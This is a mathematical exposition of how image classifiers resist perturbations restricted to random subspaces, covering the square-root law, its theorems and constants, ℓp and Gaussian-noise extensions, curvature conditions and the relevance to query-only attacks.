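# Robustness of classifiers to perturbations confined to random low-dimensional subspaces

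## Worst-case, random and semi-random noise

The robustness of a classifier at a given input is the length of the smallest change to that input that makes the classifier pick a different class. This length depends heavily on which changes are allowed. Image-recognition networks are fragile when the change can be in any direction, but they can tolerate changes hundreds of times longer when the direction is random. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies an intermediate case, where the change can be in any direction within a randomly chosen subspace of the input space. Its main result, the square-root law, is that for an input of d numbers and a random subspace of m dimensions, the smallest label-changing perturbation within the subspace is about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest unrestricted one, provided the surface separating the classes is flat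 enough.

The law is relevant to security as well as geometry. Someone attacking a commercial image-recognition service usually cannot inspect the network, so they must learn about it by submitting inputs and reading the outputs.

### Classifiers, boundaries and gradients

A classifier here is a function f that takes a point x in R^d (a list of d real numbers) and returns L scores, one for each class. The predicted class, or label, is the one with the highest score. For a colour image, the d numbers are the red, green and blue values of every pixel, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528. A perturbation is a vector r added to the input, and its size is its Euclidean length ‖r‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

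The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score, and crossing it changes the label. The vector r* is the shortest perturbation that takes x to the boundary, so its length ‖r*‖ is the distance from x to the boundary. This distance is the unit of length in what follows.

With two classes a single number is enough to describe the output: let f(x) be the score of the first class minus the score of the second, so that the sign of f decides the label. The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of f, one per input coordinate. It points in the direction in which f climbs fastest, and the slope of f along any unit vector v equals the dot product of ∇f(x) with v. A linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b has the same gradient w everywhere and a flat boundary at right angles to w. The shortest way across therefore runs straight along w, and Moosavi-Dezfooli,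 Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give it in closed form:

r* = −f(x) w / ‖w‖², with length ‖r*‖ = |f(x)| / ‖w‖.

With more than two classes each rival class has its own flat boundary, and ‖r*‖ is the distance to the nearest of them.

Deep networks have curved boundaries, and no such formula covers them. The DeepFool algorithm replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, takes the step that would reach the boundary if the approximation were exact, and repeats until the label flips. The procedure is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation, so the lengths it returns are upper estimates of ‖r*‖. Even so, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the average perturbation was only 0.27% of the length of the image vector for the network CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet.

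### Fragile to chosen changes, tolerant of noise

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used a numerical optimiser with full access to the network to search for small perturbations that would change its predicted label. They found one for every sample on every network they studied, and called the altered inputs adversarial examples.

Their experiments compared chosen and random perturbations on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. One small network misclassified every image under chosen perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, with pixel values from 0 to 1). Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3, about five times the size of the chosen perturbations, caused an error rate of 5%. In a further test at a noise level of 1, the digits were hardly readable to a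 person, but 51% were still classified correctly.

Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain why a network can classify images correctly under heavy noise but fail after a change too faint to see. They guessed that adversarial examples occupy pockets of extremely low probability that nevertheless lie close to virtually every image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. They added that they had no deep understanding of how often such pockets occur.

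Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation based on linearity. If every coordinate of x changes by the same tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, all the contributions to a linear score w·x have the same sign. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of coordinates even though each coordinate changes only slightly. Noise with mean zero has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so on average it does not change the score.

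One of their control experiments is consistent with this explanation. A network trained on ordinary digits misclassified 89.4% of images perturbed along the sign of the gradient. Training on randomly perturbed images barely changed this error rate (86.2% with one kind of noise, 90.4% with another), whereas training on gradient-sign perturbations reduced it to 17.9%.

An expected value of zero does not settle how much noise a classifier can take, though, because a single draw rarely lands on its mean. One needs to know how far a typical draw strays. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, worked this out for linear classifiers with two classes, and the √d factor in the later law originates there. They drew a sphere around the input and asked how large it can grow before more than a small share p of its points fall on the wrong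 side of the boundary. For p below 1/12, and on average over the data, they proved that

√d / √(2 ln(2/p)) ≤ radius / ‖r*‖ ≤ 1 / √(1 − (12p)^(1/d)).

Both bounds grow as √d when p is fixed. For p = 1% and d = 2,500, the formula gives a tolerable noise level between 15 and 34 times the distance to the boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on real data to tell handwritten 4s from 5s. The average distance to the boundary was 0.08 and the average noise radius was 0.97, a ratio of about 12, which is within the bounds of 8.6 to 19 for 784 pixels. Two classifiers with curved boundaries, which the theorem did not cover, had ratios of about 11 and 10. These results were encouraging, but they came from one easy task with two classes and left open what happens in a large network or when the attacker has more than one direction to use.

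### From one direction to a subspace

In 2016 Fawzi and colleagues brought the worst case and the random case under one definition. Let S be a subspace of R^d, meaning all the vectors that one can build by scaling and adding some fixed list of directions, and let k̂(x) stand for the predicted class at x. The smallest label-changing perturbation inside S is

r*(S) = argmin ‖r‖ over all r in S with k̂(x + r) ≠ k̂(x).

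A perturbation that lands exactly on the boundary counts as changing the label. The three regimes differ only in the choice of S:

- In the worst case S is the whole input space (m = d). Nothing restricts the search, and r*(S) is r* itself.
- For random noise S is a single line (m = 1) along a direction v drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. The search can only slide the input back and forth along v until the label changes.
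- For semi-random noise S is a random subspace of any dimension m, the span of m directions drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere.

In semi-random noise, the subspace is chosen at random, without regard to the classifier or the image, but the search within it is as adversarial as in the worst case and finds the best perturbation available there to a fully informed attacker. A vector picked at random from a random subspace would be no more harmful than one picked at random from the whole space, so the entire gain over random noise comes from the search. Adding directions to a subspace cannot lengthen r*(S), since all the earlier perturbations remain available.

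For a 224 by 224 colour image, the factor √(d/m) in the square-root law is 388 for a single random direction, 123 for ten, and 10 for a subspace with 1% of the dimensions (m = 1,505). GoogLeNet's average worst-case perturbation was 0.19% of the length of the image. At that distance from the boundary, purely random noise would need about 74% of the image's length to change the label, while semi-random noise would need about 23% with m = 10 and about 2% with m = 1,505. A 2% perturbation may well be too small to notice, even though it is confined to 1% of the dimensions.

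Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the progression with a photograph of a cauliflower that the VGG-F network labels "artichoke" after each kind of perturbation. The random noise is plainly visible, and the semi-random noise with m = 10 is much less so.

Two details of the definition affect how to interpret such figures. First, it doesn't limit individual pixel values, so a long perturbation may leave the range that an image file can store. The search by Szegedy and colleagues did respect that range. Second, the random case differs slightly from the one in the 2015 analysis, which defined a radius for a whole sphere and tolerated a certain share of failures. Here the length is measured along one randomly drawn line and varies from draw to draw, so a theorem about it can only hold with high probability.

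Later work extended the comparison to other noise distributions, such as those in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018). Researchers are still studying the underlying fragility, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Attackers who can only send queries

DeepFool and similar methods need the gradient, which they usually get by backpropagation, an algorithm that computes derivatives by working backwards through the network's weights. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, observed that most real-world systems do not release their weights or structure. They studied an attacker who can query the system with any input and see the output but has no other access.

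Queries take time and often cost money. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cite an image-screening service that charged at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so a million-query attack would cost about $2,400.

How much a query reveals depends on the system. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's output scores, such as a probability for each class. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the predicted class. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) considered this second setting far closer to real applications. Actual services can fall in between. Ilyas and colleagues described Google's Cloud Vision service as returning confidence values for a handful of top classes, with values that did not sum to one.

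Scores allow the attacker to measure a slope without any derivatives. Pick a direction v, step a small distance h forwards and backwards along it, and compare the two outputs:

slope along v ≈ [f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)] / (2h).

This finite difference takes two queries, and its error shrinks with the square of h, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.0001. A one-sided version, [f(x + hv) − f(x)] / h, needs only one new query per direction once the attacker knows f(x), but is less accurate. According to *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), attacks of both kinds widely use the one-sided form with a random v.

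Measuring the slope along every coordinate recovers the whole gradient but requires two queries per coordinate. The network Inception-v3 takes inputs with 268,203 coordinates, so the gradient at one point requires 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. An attacker who uses m random directions instead needs only 2m queries per point, but learns only the part of the gradient that lies in their span. That span is a random subspace of the kind defined above, so the square-root law is relevant to how many directions are enough.

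With labels alone, the finite difference is useless at most points because x + hv and x − hv receive the same label. The attacker can first move to the boundary, where a small step may change the label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) estimates the direction of the gradient from whether such steps change it. A cruder method is to choose one random direction and walk along it until the label changes. Brendel and colleagues set this aside as naive because its perturbations are very visible and orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks. This is the m = 1 regime, in which the required perturbation exceeds the worst-case one by the full factor of √d.

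## The square-root law for flat decision boundaries

For a linear classifier, the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation inside any subspace is exactly the distance to the boundary divided by the alignment of the weight vector with the subspace. A random m-dimensional subspace usually has an alignment close to √(m/d) with any vector chosen beforehand. The square-root law follows from these two facts.

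### The smallest perturbation inside a subspace

Take two classes with f(x) = w·x + b, and let S be any subspace, random or not. Write P_S w for the projection of w onto S, meaning the vector in S that lies closest to w. The remainder w − P_S w is at right angles to everything in S, so a perturbation r in S changes the score by

w·r = (P_S w)·r.

Only the part of the weight vector that lies in S has any effect. To reach the boundary, r must change the score by exactly −f(x). The dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, with equality when they point the same way, so the shortest suitable r runs along P_S w:

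r*(S) = −f(x) P_S w / ‖P_S w‖², with length ‖r*(S)‖ = |f(x)| / ‖P_S w‖.

This is the closed form for the unrestricted case with P_S w in place of w. Since ‖r*‖ = |f(x)| / ‖w‖, dividing one length by the other gives

‖r*(S)‖ = ‖r*‖ / a, where a = ‖P_S w‖ / ‖w‖.

The alignment a is the cosine of the angle between w and S. If S contains w, then a = 1 and the restriction does not increase the size of the perturbation needed to reach the boundary. If S is at right angles to w, then a = 0, and Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) point out in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* that moving within such a subspace brings the input no closer to the boundary. By the identity, an attacker limited to perturbations of size at most ε can move an input to the boundary exactly when its distance from the boundary is at most aε.

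Nothing so far is approximate or random. When S is random, all the uncertainty about the length of the perturbation comes from a.

### The alignment of a random subspace

A subspace spanned by uniformly drawn directions has no preferred orientation. Rotate the whole space so that S lies along the first m coordinate axes. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so a stays the same, but the fixed direction w/‖w‖ turns into a uniformly random unit vector y. Therefore

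a² = y₁² + y₂² + … + y_m².

The squares of the d coordinates of y add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square has a mean of 1/d. The mean of a² is therefore m/d. If a² always equaled its mean, the length of the perturbation would be exactly √(d/m) times ‖r*‖.

To see how far a² strays from m/d, build y by drawing d independent standard normal numbers g₁, …, g_d and dividing the list by its length:

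a² = (g₁² + … + g_m²) / (g₁² + … + g_d²).

For d = 150,528, the denominator has a standard deviation of only 0.36% of its mean, so it is nearly constant. The numerator has only m terms, and its standard deviation is √(2/m) of its mean, or 45% for m = 10, 14% for m = 100 and 3.6% for m = 1,505. The relative standard deviation of a itself is about half as large.

When m is much smaller than d, the precision of the law therefore depends almost entirely on m. A hundred random directions give about the same relative precision in ten thousand dimensions as in ten million.

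A theorem needs a bound on the probability of a large deviation. Fawzi and colleagues took theirs from Dasgupta and Gupta's proof of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result on how well random projections preserve lengths. For any β below 1,

P(a² ≤ βm/d) ≤ exp[(m/2)(1 − β + ln β)],

and the same expression bounds P(a² ≥ βm/d) for β above 1. The exponent is negative for every β other than 1 and proportional to m, so for a fixed β the chance of a deviation shrinks exponentially as the subspace grows.

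The form of this bound is easiest to derive if one treats the denominator above as exactly d. Let G be the numerator. Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance that a positive quantity is large by its mean, gives for any t > 0

P(G ≤ βm) ≤ e^(tβm) · E[e^(−tG)] = e^(tβm) (1 + 2t)^(−m/2).

The right-hand side is smallest at t = (1/β − 1)/2, where it equals the bound above. Dasgupta and Gupta's proof accounts for the random denominator and gives the same expression.

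Dohmatob and colleagues use a simpler version, in which a is at least √(m/d) − t with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²d/2). For d = 150,528 and a probability of 95%, t is 0.0070. With m = 1,505, the typical alignment is 0.100, so the lower bound is 0.093. With m = 10, the typical alignment is 0.0082 and the lower bound is 0.0012. Below m = 8, t exceeds √(m/d), so the bound is negative and uninformative at this level of confidence.

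These alignments are small even for subspaces with many dimensions. The weight vector is typically almost perpendicular to a random subspace of 1,505 dimensions, at an angle of about 84 degrees. The attack still works at ten times the distance to the boundary because the search can use all of the weight vector's small component within the subspace.

### Theorem 1 and its constants

Theorem 1 of Fawzi and colleagues (2016) turns the tail bound into a statement about lengths. Let f be a linear classifier with L classes, S a random m-dimensional subspace and δ a small positive number. Define

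ζ1(m, δ) = 1 / [1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m],

ζ2(m, δ) = 1 / max{δ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m)))}.

Then, with probability exceeding 1 − 2(L+1)δ,

√ζ1 · √(d/m) · ‖r*‖ ≤ ‖r*(S)‖ ≤ √ζ2 · √(d/m) · ‖r*‖.

The constants ζ1 and ζ2 come from solving the tail bound for β. The chance that a² exceeds (1/ζ1)·m/d is at most δ, and so is the chance that it falls below (1/ζ2)·m/d. The maximum in ζ2 combines two valid solutions. The first is tighter for small m but never exceeds 1/e, while the second approaches 1 as m grows. Neither ζ1 nor ζ2 depends on d.

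With two classes there is only one boundary, and the two tails together have probability at most 2δ. The table uses δ = 0.05, so the theorem's range holds with probability at least 90%. The last column gives the central 90% range, computed directly from the distribution of a. All lengths are in multiples of ‖r*‖, and d = 150,528.

| m | √(d/m) | Median length | Range from Theorem 1 | Actual 90% range |
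|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 388 | 575 | 120 to 12,800 | 198 to 6,190 |
| 10 | 123 | 127 | 75 to 273 | 91 to 195 |
| 100 | 39 | 39 | 33 to 48 | 35 to 44 |
| 1,505 | 10 | 10 | 9.6 to 10.5 | 9.7 to 10.3 |

When the random subspace has at least 100 dimensions, √(d/m) is a good prediction for an individual draw. With ten dimensions, it is accurate to within a factor of about 1.6 in 90% of draws. With one dimension, it gives the order of magnitude at best.

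With L classes, the identity applies separately to the boundary with each rival class k, with the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in place of w. Let r^k be the shortest perturbation that crosses this boundary, and r^k(S) the shortest one in S that does. Then r* and r*(S) are the shortest of the r^k and r^k(S), respectively, over all rivals. The nearest rival in the full space may not be the nearest one in S.

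The upper bound needs only one application of the two-class result. Let p be the nearest rival class in the full space. Crossing its boundary inside S changes the label, so ‖r*(S)‖ ≤ ‖r^p(S)‖. The lower bound requires every rival's boundary to be far away inside S, since any of them could be the closest there. The proof adds up the failure probabilities of all the classes, which gives the factor L + 1. A total of Lδ would be enough, because the lower bound fails for each of the L − 1 rivals with probability at most δ, and the upper bound fails for p with probability at most δ.

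For a network with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, δ = 0.05 makes the stated probability negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee requires δ of about 0.000025. Because δ enters the bounds mainly through its logarithm divided by m, such a small δ widens the interval only slightly when m is large. With m = 1,505, the length lies between 0.92 and 1.10 times √(d/m)‖r*‖. With m = 100, it lies between 0.73 and 1.62 times that value.

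### A single random direction

At m = 1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's bounds run from about 0.31√d to 33√d. The actual 90% range runs from 0.51√d to 16√d, so looseness in the proof increases the ratio of the upper end to the lower by a factor of only about three. The rest of the width comes from variation between directions, and Fawzi and colleagues describe the wide interval at m = 1 as unavoidable.

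With one direction v, the alignment is the absolute value of a single coordinate of a random unit vector. In high dimension √d times that coordinate is very nearly a standard normal number g, so

‖r*(S)‖ ≈ √d ‖r*‖ / |g|.

Values of g near zero are the most likely, and they correspond to directions almost parallel to the boundary, along which the input must travel far to cross it. The required length exceeds 10√d‖r*‖ for about 8% of directions and 100√d‖r*‖ for about 0.8%. The chance that it exceeds t√d‖r*‖ is about 0.8/t for large t, which falls so slowly that the mean length is infinite. An average over sampled directions therefore keeps growing as more directions are sampled.

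The useful summary here is the median length, which is √d‖r*‖/0.674, or about 1.5√d‖r*‖, because half of all standard normal draws have an absolute value below 0.674. For GoogLeNet, using the median raises the earlier estimate for purely random noise from 74% of the image's length to about 109%.

Adding a second direction to the subspace makes the mean finite, because the perturbation can then point anywhere in a plane. The mean is 1.77√(d/m)‖r*‖ at m = 2 and 1.08√(d/m)‖r*‖ at m = 10.

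In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues avoided the infinite mean by using the radius at which a fixed share of random perturbations cross the boundary, instead of averaging the length needed to cross it. For a share of 1% in high dimension, the normal approximation gives a radius of √d‖r*‖/2.33, which is 12.0 times the distance to the boundary for 784 pixels. This agrees with the ratio they measured on handwritten digits.

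These calculations assume that the attacker can move in either direction along v. With two classes, only one of v and −v leads towards the boundary, so an attacker who only adds v will fail half the time, however large the perturbation.

Random noise is more effective when there are more classes. In the extreme case, an input has 999 rival classes whose boundaries are equally distant and mutually perpendicular. A random line then first crosses the boundary it meets most directly, and the median length drops from 1.5 to about 0.3 times √d‖r*‖. Real boundaries are neither equally distant nor perpendicular, so the median for a large network should lie between these two figures. The effect fades as m grows, because every boundary then has nearly the same alignment with S.

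### Perturbations measured in other norms

Euclidean length is only one measure of size. An attacker who wants a change to be invisible may prefer to limit the largest change to any single pixel value, or the total change over all pixels. The ℓ_p norms cover these cases:

‖r‖_p = (|r₁|^p + … + |r_d|^p)^(1/p).

The ℓ_p norm is Euclidean length when p = 2, the sum of absolute changes when p = 1, and the largest absolute change in the limit p = ∞. Each p from 1 to ∞ has a dual exponent q defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1, so 2 is its own dual, and 1 and ∞ are dual to each other. Hölder's inequality gives |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖r‖_p, and for every w some nonzero r attains equality. The argument used for Euclidean length then gives the ℓ_p distance from x to a flat boundary as |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q. When p = ∞, the denominator is the sum of the absolute weights, which also appears in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation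 of adversarial examples.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, extended this formula to subspaces. They assume that there is a linear map U from R^m onto S that preserves ℓ_p length. Their lemma is

min {‖r‖_p : r in S, f(x + r) = 0} = |f(x)| / ‖Uᵀw‖_q.

The entries of Uᵀw are the slopes of f along the m directions that U assigns to the axes of R^m. To prove the lemma, we write r = Uz with z in R^m. Then ‖r‖_p = ‖z‖_p and w·r = (Uᵀw)·z, so the result follows from Hölder's inequality in R^m. Godfrey and colleagues derive the same result using Lagrange multipliers. When p = 2, every subspace has such a map U, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and ‖Uᵀw‖₂ = ‖P_S w‖.

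For other values of p the assumption is restrictive, and a subspace in general position does not satisfy it. It does hold for the span of any m coordinate axes, which is the case of an attacker who can alter only m of the d pixel values. If those coordinates are a random subset, each of the d terms |w_i|^q enters the sum with probability m/d, so

E[‖Uᵀw‖_q^q] = (m/d) ‖w‖_q^q.

Taking q-th roots suggests ‖Uᵀw‖_q ≈ (m/d)^(1/q) ‖w‖_q. The smallest perturbation on the chosen coordinates is then about **(d/m)^(1/q)** times as large, in the ℓ_p norm, as the smallest unrestricted one. When 1% of the coordinates are chosen, this factor is 100 at p = ∞, 32 at p = 4, 10 at p = 2 and 4.6 at p = 1.5.

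Godfrey and colleagues write the last step as an equality of means, but it is only an approximation, because the mean of a square root is generally smaller than the square root of the mean. The approximation is good if the weight is spread over many coordinates and m is not tiny. It fails badly for w = (1, 0, …, 0). A random subset then contains the one useful coordinate with probability m/d, in which case the attacker needs no larger a perturbation than without the restriction. Otherwise, the attacker cannot change the label.

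The factor of d/m at p = ∞ is consistent with the square-root law, because the first compares the largest coordinate changes and the second compares Euclidean lengths. Suppose that the weights have similar sizes and that all d coordinates must change by e to reach the boundary. If only m coordinates may change, each must change by e·d/m. The full perturbation then has Euclidean length e√d and the restricted one has length e·d/√m, which is larger by a factor of √(d/m).

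### Why p = 1 is different

When p = 1, the dual exponent q is infinite and the factor (d/m)^(1/q) becomes 1, which would imply that an attacker restricted to a few coordinates needs no larger perturbation than an unrestricted one. The lemma still holds, and it shows why this conclusion is unreliable. The restricted distance is |f(x)| divided by the largest |w_i| among the chosen coordinates, so the best attack changes only the most influential pixel value available. How much the restriction increases the required perturbation therefore depends on how the largest weight in a random subset compares with the largest weight overall, which an argument about average weights cannot determine.

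Godfrey and colleagues offer a rough estimate for this case. They treat the weights as standard normal draws and the two maxima as though they came from independent samples, which they acknowledge is false, since one sample is part of the other. If F is the distribution function of the absolute value of a standard normal number, the factor is then approximately

F⁻¹(1 − 1/d) / F⁻¹(1 − 1/m).

For d = 150,528 this comes to 2.7 with m = 10, 1.7 with m = 100 and 1.3 with m = 1,505. Restricting the attacker therefore increases the perturbation needed, but by far less than at p = 2, where the factors are 123, 39 and 10. At m = 1 the estimate breaks down because F⁻¹(0) is zero. The simple scaling also held less well in their experiments at p = 1 than at p = 2 or p = ∞.

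### Dense noise and the choice of basis

The Euclidean proof could rotate the subspace onto the coordinate axes because rotation preserves Euclidean length. Rotation can change other ℓ_p norms. For example, rotating (1, 0, …, 0) into (1/√d, …, 1/√d) keeps its Euclidean length at 1 but changes its ℓ_1 length from 1 to √d and its ℓ_∞ length from 1 to 1/√d. When p differs from 2, it therefore matters which coordinates describe the image, how the weight vector is oriented relative to them, and whether a random direction is one coordinate axis or a mixture of them all.

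Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi treat the mixed case in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018). They draw v uniformly from the ℓ_p unit ball, the set of vectors with ‖v‖_p ≤ 1, and look for the smallest multiple α at which x + αv has a different label with probability at least τ. Small values of p produce noise concentrated in a few pixels, like salt-and-pepper specks, while p = ∞ gives every pixel an independent uniform error, a common model of rounding. If R is the smallest such multiple and R* the worst-case ℓ_p distance, their theorem for linear classifiers is

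A(τ) · d^(1/p) ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂ ≤ R / R* ≤ B(τ) · d^(1/p) ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂

for all τ below some fixed threshold. The factors A(τ) and B(τ) depend only on τ, with A(τ) = C√τ and B(τ) = 1/√(c − √(c′τ)) for universal constants C, c and c′. For p above 1 they also prove a lower bound that shrinks only like 1/√ln(1/τ), which is much better when τ is small.

The proof depends on the spread of one random number, w·v. The label changes when α times w·v is large enough to cancel f(x), and |f(x)| = R*‖w‖_q by the distance formula. A typical coordinate of v is about d^(−1/p) in size and the signs are random, so w·v has a standard deviation of about ‖w‖₂ / d^(1/p). The label therefore starts to change at α ≈ R* · d^(1/p) ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂. Markov's inequality, applied to the square of w·v, shows that |w·v| is rarely much larger than the standard deviation of w·v. The Paley–Zygmund inequality, which also uses the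 fourth power, shows that |w·v| has a non-negligible probability of not being much smaller.

At p = 2 the two norms of w cancel, and the factor is √d for every classifier. For other values of p it depends on w. At p = ∞ the factor is ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂. A classifier with w = (1, 0, …, 0) uses only one pixel, so the problem is effectively one-dimensional and random noise is about as harmful as the worst case. A classifier with equal weights on all pixels has a factor of √d. At p = 1 the single-pixel classifier has the larger factor, d compared with √d, because noise with a limited total rarely puts much on the one pixel that matters.

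For a weight vector with a uniformly random direction, the factor is close to a constant times √d for p > 1. The constant is 1 at p = 2 and √(2/π), about 0.80, at p = ∞. At p = 1 the factor grows as √(2d ln d), which is 4.9 times √d for d = 150,528. These are limits for large d, and they describe what to expect when the weights have no special relation to the pixels. Trained weights are not random, and the factor can differ for a classifier that relies on a few pixels or on a region that the noise favours.

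At p = ∞ and m = 1, the result of Godfrey and colleagues gives a factor of d, while a random weight vector under dense noise gives a factor of order √d. Both are correct because they assume different kinds of random direction. If the direction is one randomly chosen coordinate, the attacker can pick the sign of the change but can change only one pixel, and loses the contributions of all the others. If the direction is a dense mixture, every pixel contributes, but with random signs, so most contributions cancel. A sum of d such terms has a size of about √d instead of d, so the loss is only a factor of about √d.

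### Gaussian noise with unequal variances

Noise from a camera sensor is often stronger in some pixels than in others, and errors in neighbouring pixels can be correlated. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* covers this with Gaussian noise of mean zero and an arbitrary covariance matrix Σ, the table of variances and covariances between coordinates. Scaling Σ so that the variances add up to 1 gives the noise an expected squared length of 1. With R as before the smallest multiple that changes the label with probability at least τ, and with Euclidean distance to the boundary, the theorem is

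‖w‖₂ / (√(2 ln(1/τ)) ‖√Σ w‖₂) ≤ R / ‖r*‖ ≤ ‖w‖₂ / (√(1 − √(3τ)) ‖√Σ w‖₂)

for τ below 1/3. Here √Σ is the matrix whose square is Σ, and ‖√Σ w‖₂ is the standard deviation of the change in score that one draw of noise causes.

For two classes, the change in score is normally distributed, so the exact value is R = ‖r*‖ · ‖w‖₂ / (z ‖√Σ w‖₂), where a standard normal variable exceeds z with probability τ. At τ = 1%, the exact constant 1/z is 0.43, and the theorem's bounds are 0.33 and 1.10.

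Equal and independent variances of 1/d give the familiar factor √d. Otherwise the factor depends on how much of the noise falls along w. If w has unit length and Σ has variances λ₁², …, λ_d² along perpendicular directions u₁, …, u_d, the factor is

1 / √(λ₁²(u₁·w)² + … + λ_d²(u_d·w)²).

Noise concentrated along the weight vector w changes the label at a much smaller size, while noise with no component along w may never change it. If w is unrelated to the noise, each (u_i·w)² is about 1/d. The factor then returns to about √d however unequal the variances are, as long as the noise is not confined to very few directions.

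The same formula shows how much an attacker gains by searching a subspace instead of drawing from it at random. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and confined to an m-dimensional subspace S, with variance 1/m in each of m perpendicular directions. Then ‖√Σ w‖₂ = a‖w‖₂/√m, where a is the alignment, and the factor is √m/a. For a random subspace, a is about √(m/d), so the factor is about √d for any m. Searching the same subspace for the best perturbation gives a factor of 1/a, or about √(d/m), which is exactly √m times smaller.

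## Curved boundaries and whole datasets

The boundaries of a deep network are curved, so the identity ‖r*(S)‖ = ‖r*‖/a applies only to the plane tangent to the boundary at the point nearest the input. A search in a random subspace crosses that plane far from the tangent point, where the boundary may have curved away from it. The square-root law still holds if the gap between the boundary and the plane there is small compared with ‖r*‖.

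### Measuring curvature with balls

Fawzi and colleagues measure the curvature of the boundary between two classes by fitting balls against it. For each point p on the boundary, they find the largest ball that touches the boundary at p and lies entirely in the region of the first class, do the same for the second class, and keep the smaller of the two radii. The curvature is κ = 1/q, where q is the smallest of these radii over all points on the boundary.

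A flat boundary leaves room for balls of any size, so κ = 0. For a sphere of radius R, κ = 1/R. Two parallel planes a distance 2R apart also have κ = 1/R, even though each is flat, because no ball of radius greater than R fits between them. At a sharp corner no ball fits, so κ is infinite.

With more than two classes, each pair of classes has its own κ. The boundaries of different pairs meet at corners even in a linear classifier, so a single κ for the combined boundary would usually be infinite.

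### How much bending the law tolerates

Within S, the shortest path from the input to the touching plane has length ‖r*‖/a, or about √(d/m)‖r*‖. Nearly all of this length is sideways movement. For m/d = 1%, the path is 10‖r*‖ long and ends 9.95‖r*‖ from the touching point. At a sideways distance s, a sphere of radius 1/κ has departed from its tangent plane by about κs²/2, so the boundary has bent by up to about

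κ (d/m) ‖r*‖² / 2.

For this to be small beside ‖r*‖, κ‖r*‖ must be small beside 2m/d.

Theorem 2 of Fawzi and colleagues makes the argument exact. Let r^k be the shortest perturbation across the boundary with rival class k, let κ be the curvature of that boundary, and let ζ1 and ζ2 be the constants from Theorem 1. If

κ‖r^k‖ ≤ 0.2 m / (ζ2 d),

then, with probability larger than 1 − 4δ,

(1 − 0.625T) √ζ1 √(d/m) ≤ ‖r^k(S)‖ / ‖r^k‖ ≤ (1 + 2.25T) √ζ2 √(d/m), where T = κ‖r^k‖ζ2 d/m.

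The condition keeps T at or below 0.2, so curvature multiplies the flat-boundary bounds by at least 0.875 and at most 1.45. When κ = 0, the bounds are those of Theorem 1.

The proof places two balls of radius 1/κ against the boundary at its nearest point, one on each side. The far ball lies in the rival class's region, so a perturbation that reaches it changes the label, and the distance to this ball within S is an upper bound. The near ball contains the input and lies in the region of the input's own class, so the label cannot change until the perturbation leaves this ball, which gives the lower bound. Each distance is the length of a line segment that leaves the input at angle θ to r^k and ends on a circle, so plane geometry gives both. The cosine of θ is the alignment a, and Theorem 1 gives the range of a.

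Corollary 1 extends the result to several classes. Some classes may share no boundary with the predicted one, which makes ‖r^k‖ infinite and the condition impossible to satisfy. The corollary therefore ignores every rival at a distance of at least 1.45√ζ2 √(d/m)‖r*‖, since such a rival is too far away to be the first one the search reaches. If the condition holds for all the others, then

0.875 √ζ1 √(d/m) ‖r*‖ ≤ ‖r*(S)‖ ≤ 1.45 √ζ2 √(d/m) ‖r*‖

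with probability larger than 1 − 4(L+2)δ.

For 1,000 classes, m = 1,505, d = 150,528 and 95% confidence, these bounds are 0.80 and 1.59 times √(d/m)‖r*‖, compared with 0.92 and 1.10 for a linear classifier. The boundary with the nearest rival must have a radius of at least about 600‖r*‖. The condition limits κ times the distance to each rival, so more distant rivals need flatter boundaries. The minimum radius rises to about 9,600‖r*‖ for rivals barely near enough to count.

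### A ball-shaped target

A simple example shows that a guarantee based on κ alone needs a condition of this order. Suppose that the label changes only inside a ball of radius R, and that the input lies outside it at a distance ‖r*‖ from its surface. Of all the lines through the input within S, the one that passes closest to the centre runs along the projection of r* onto S. It passes the centre at a distance of (R + ‖r*‖) sin θ and hits the ball only if this is at most R. Since cos θ = a, that means

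a² ≥ 1 − R² / (R + ‖r*‖)² ≈ 2‖r*‖/R.

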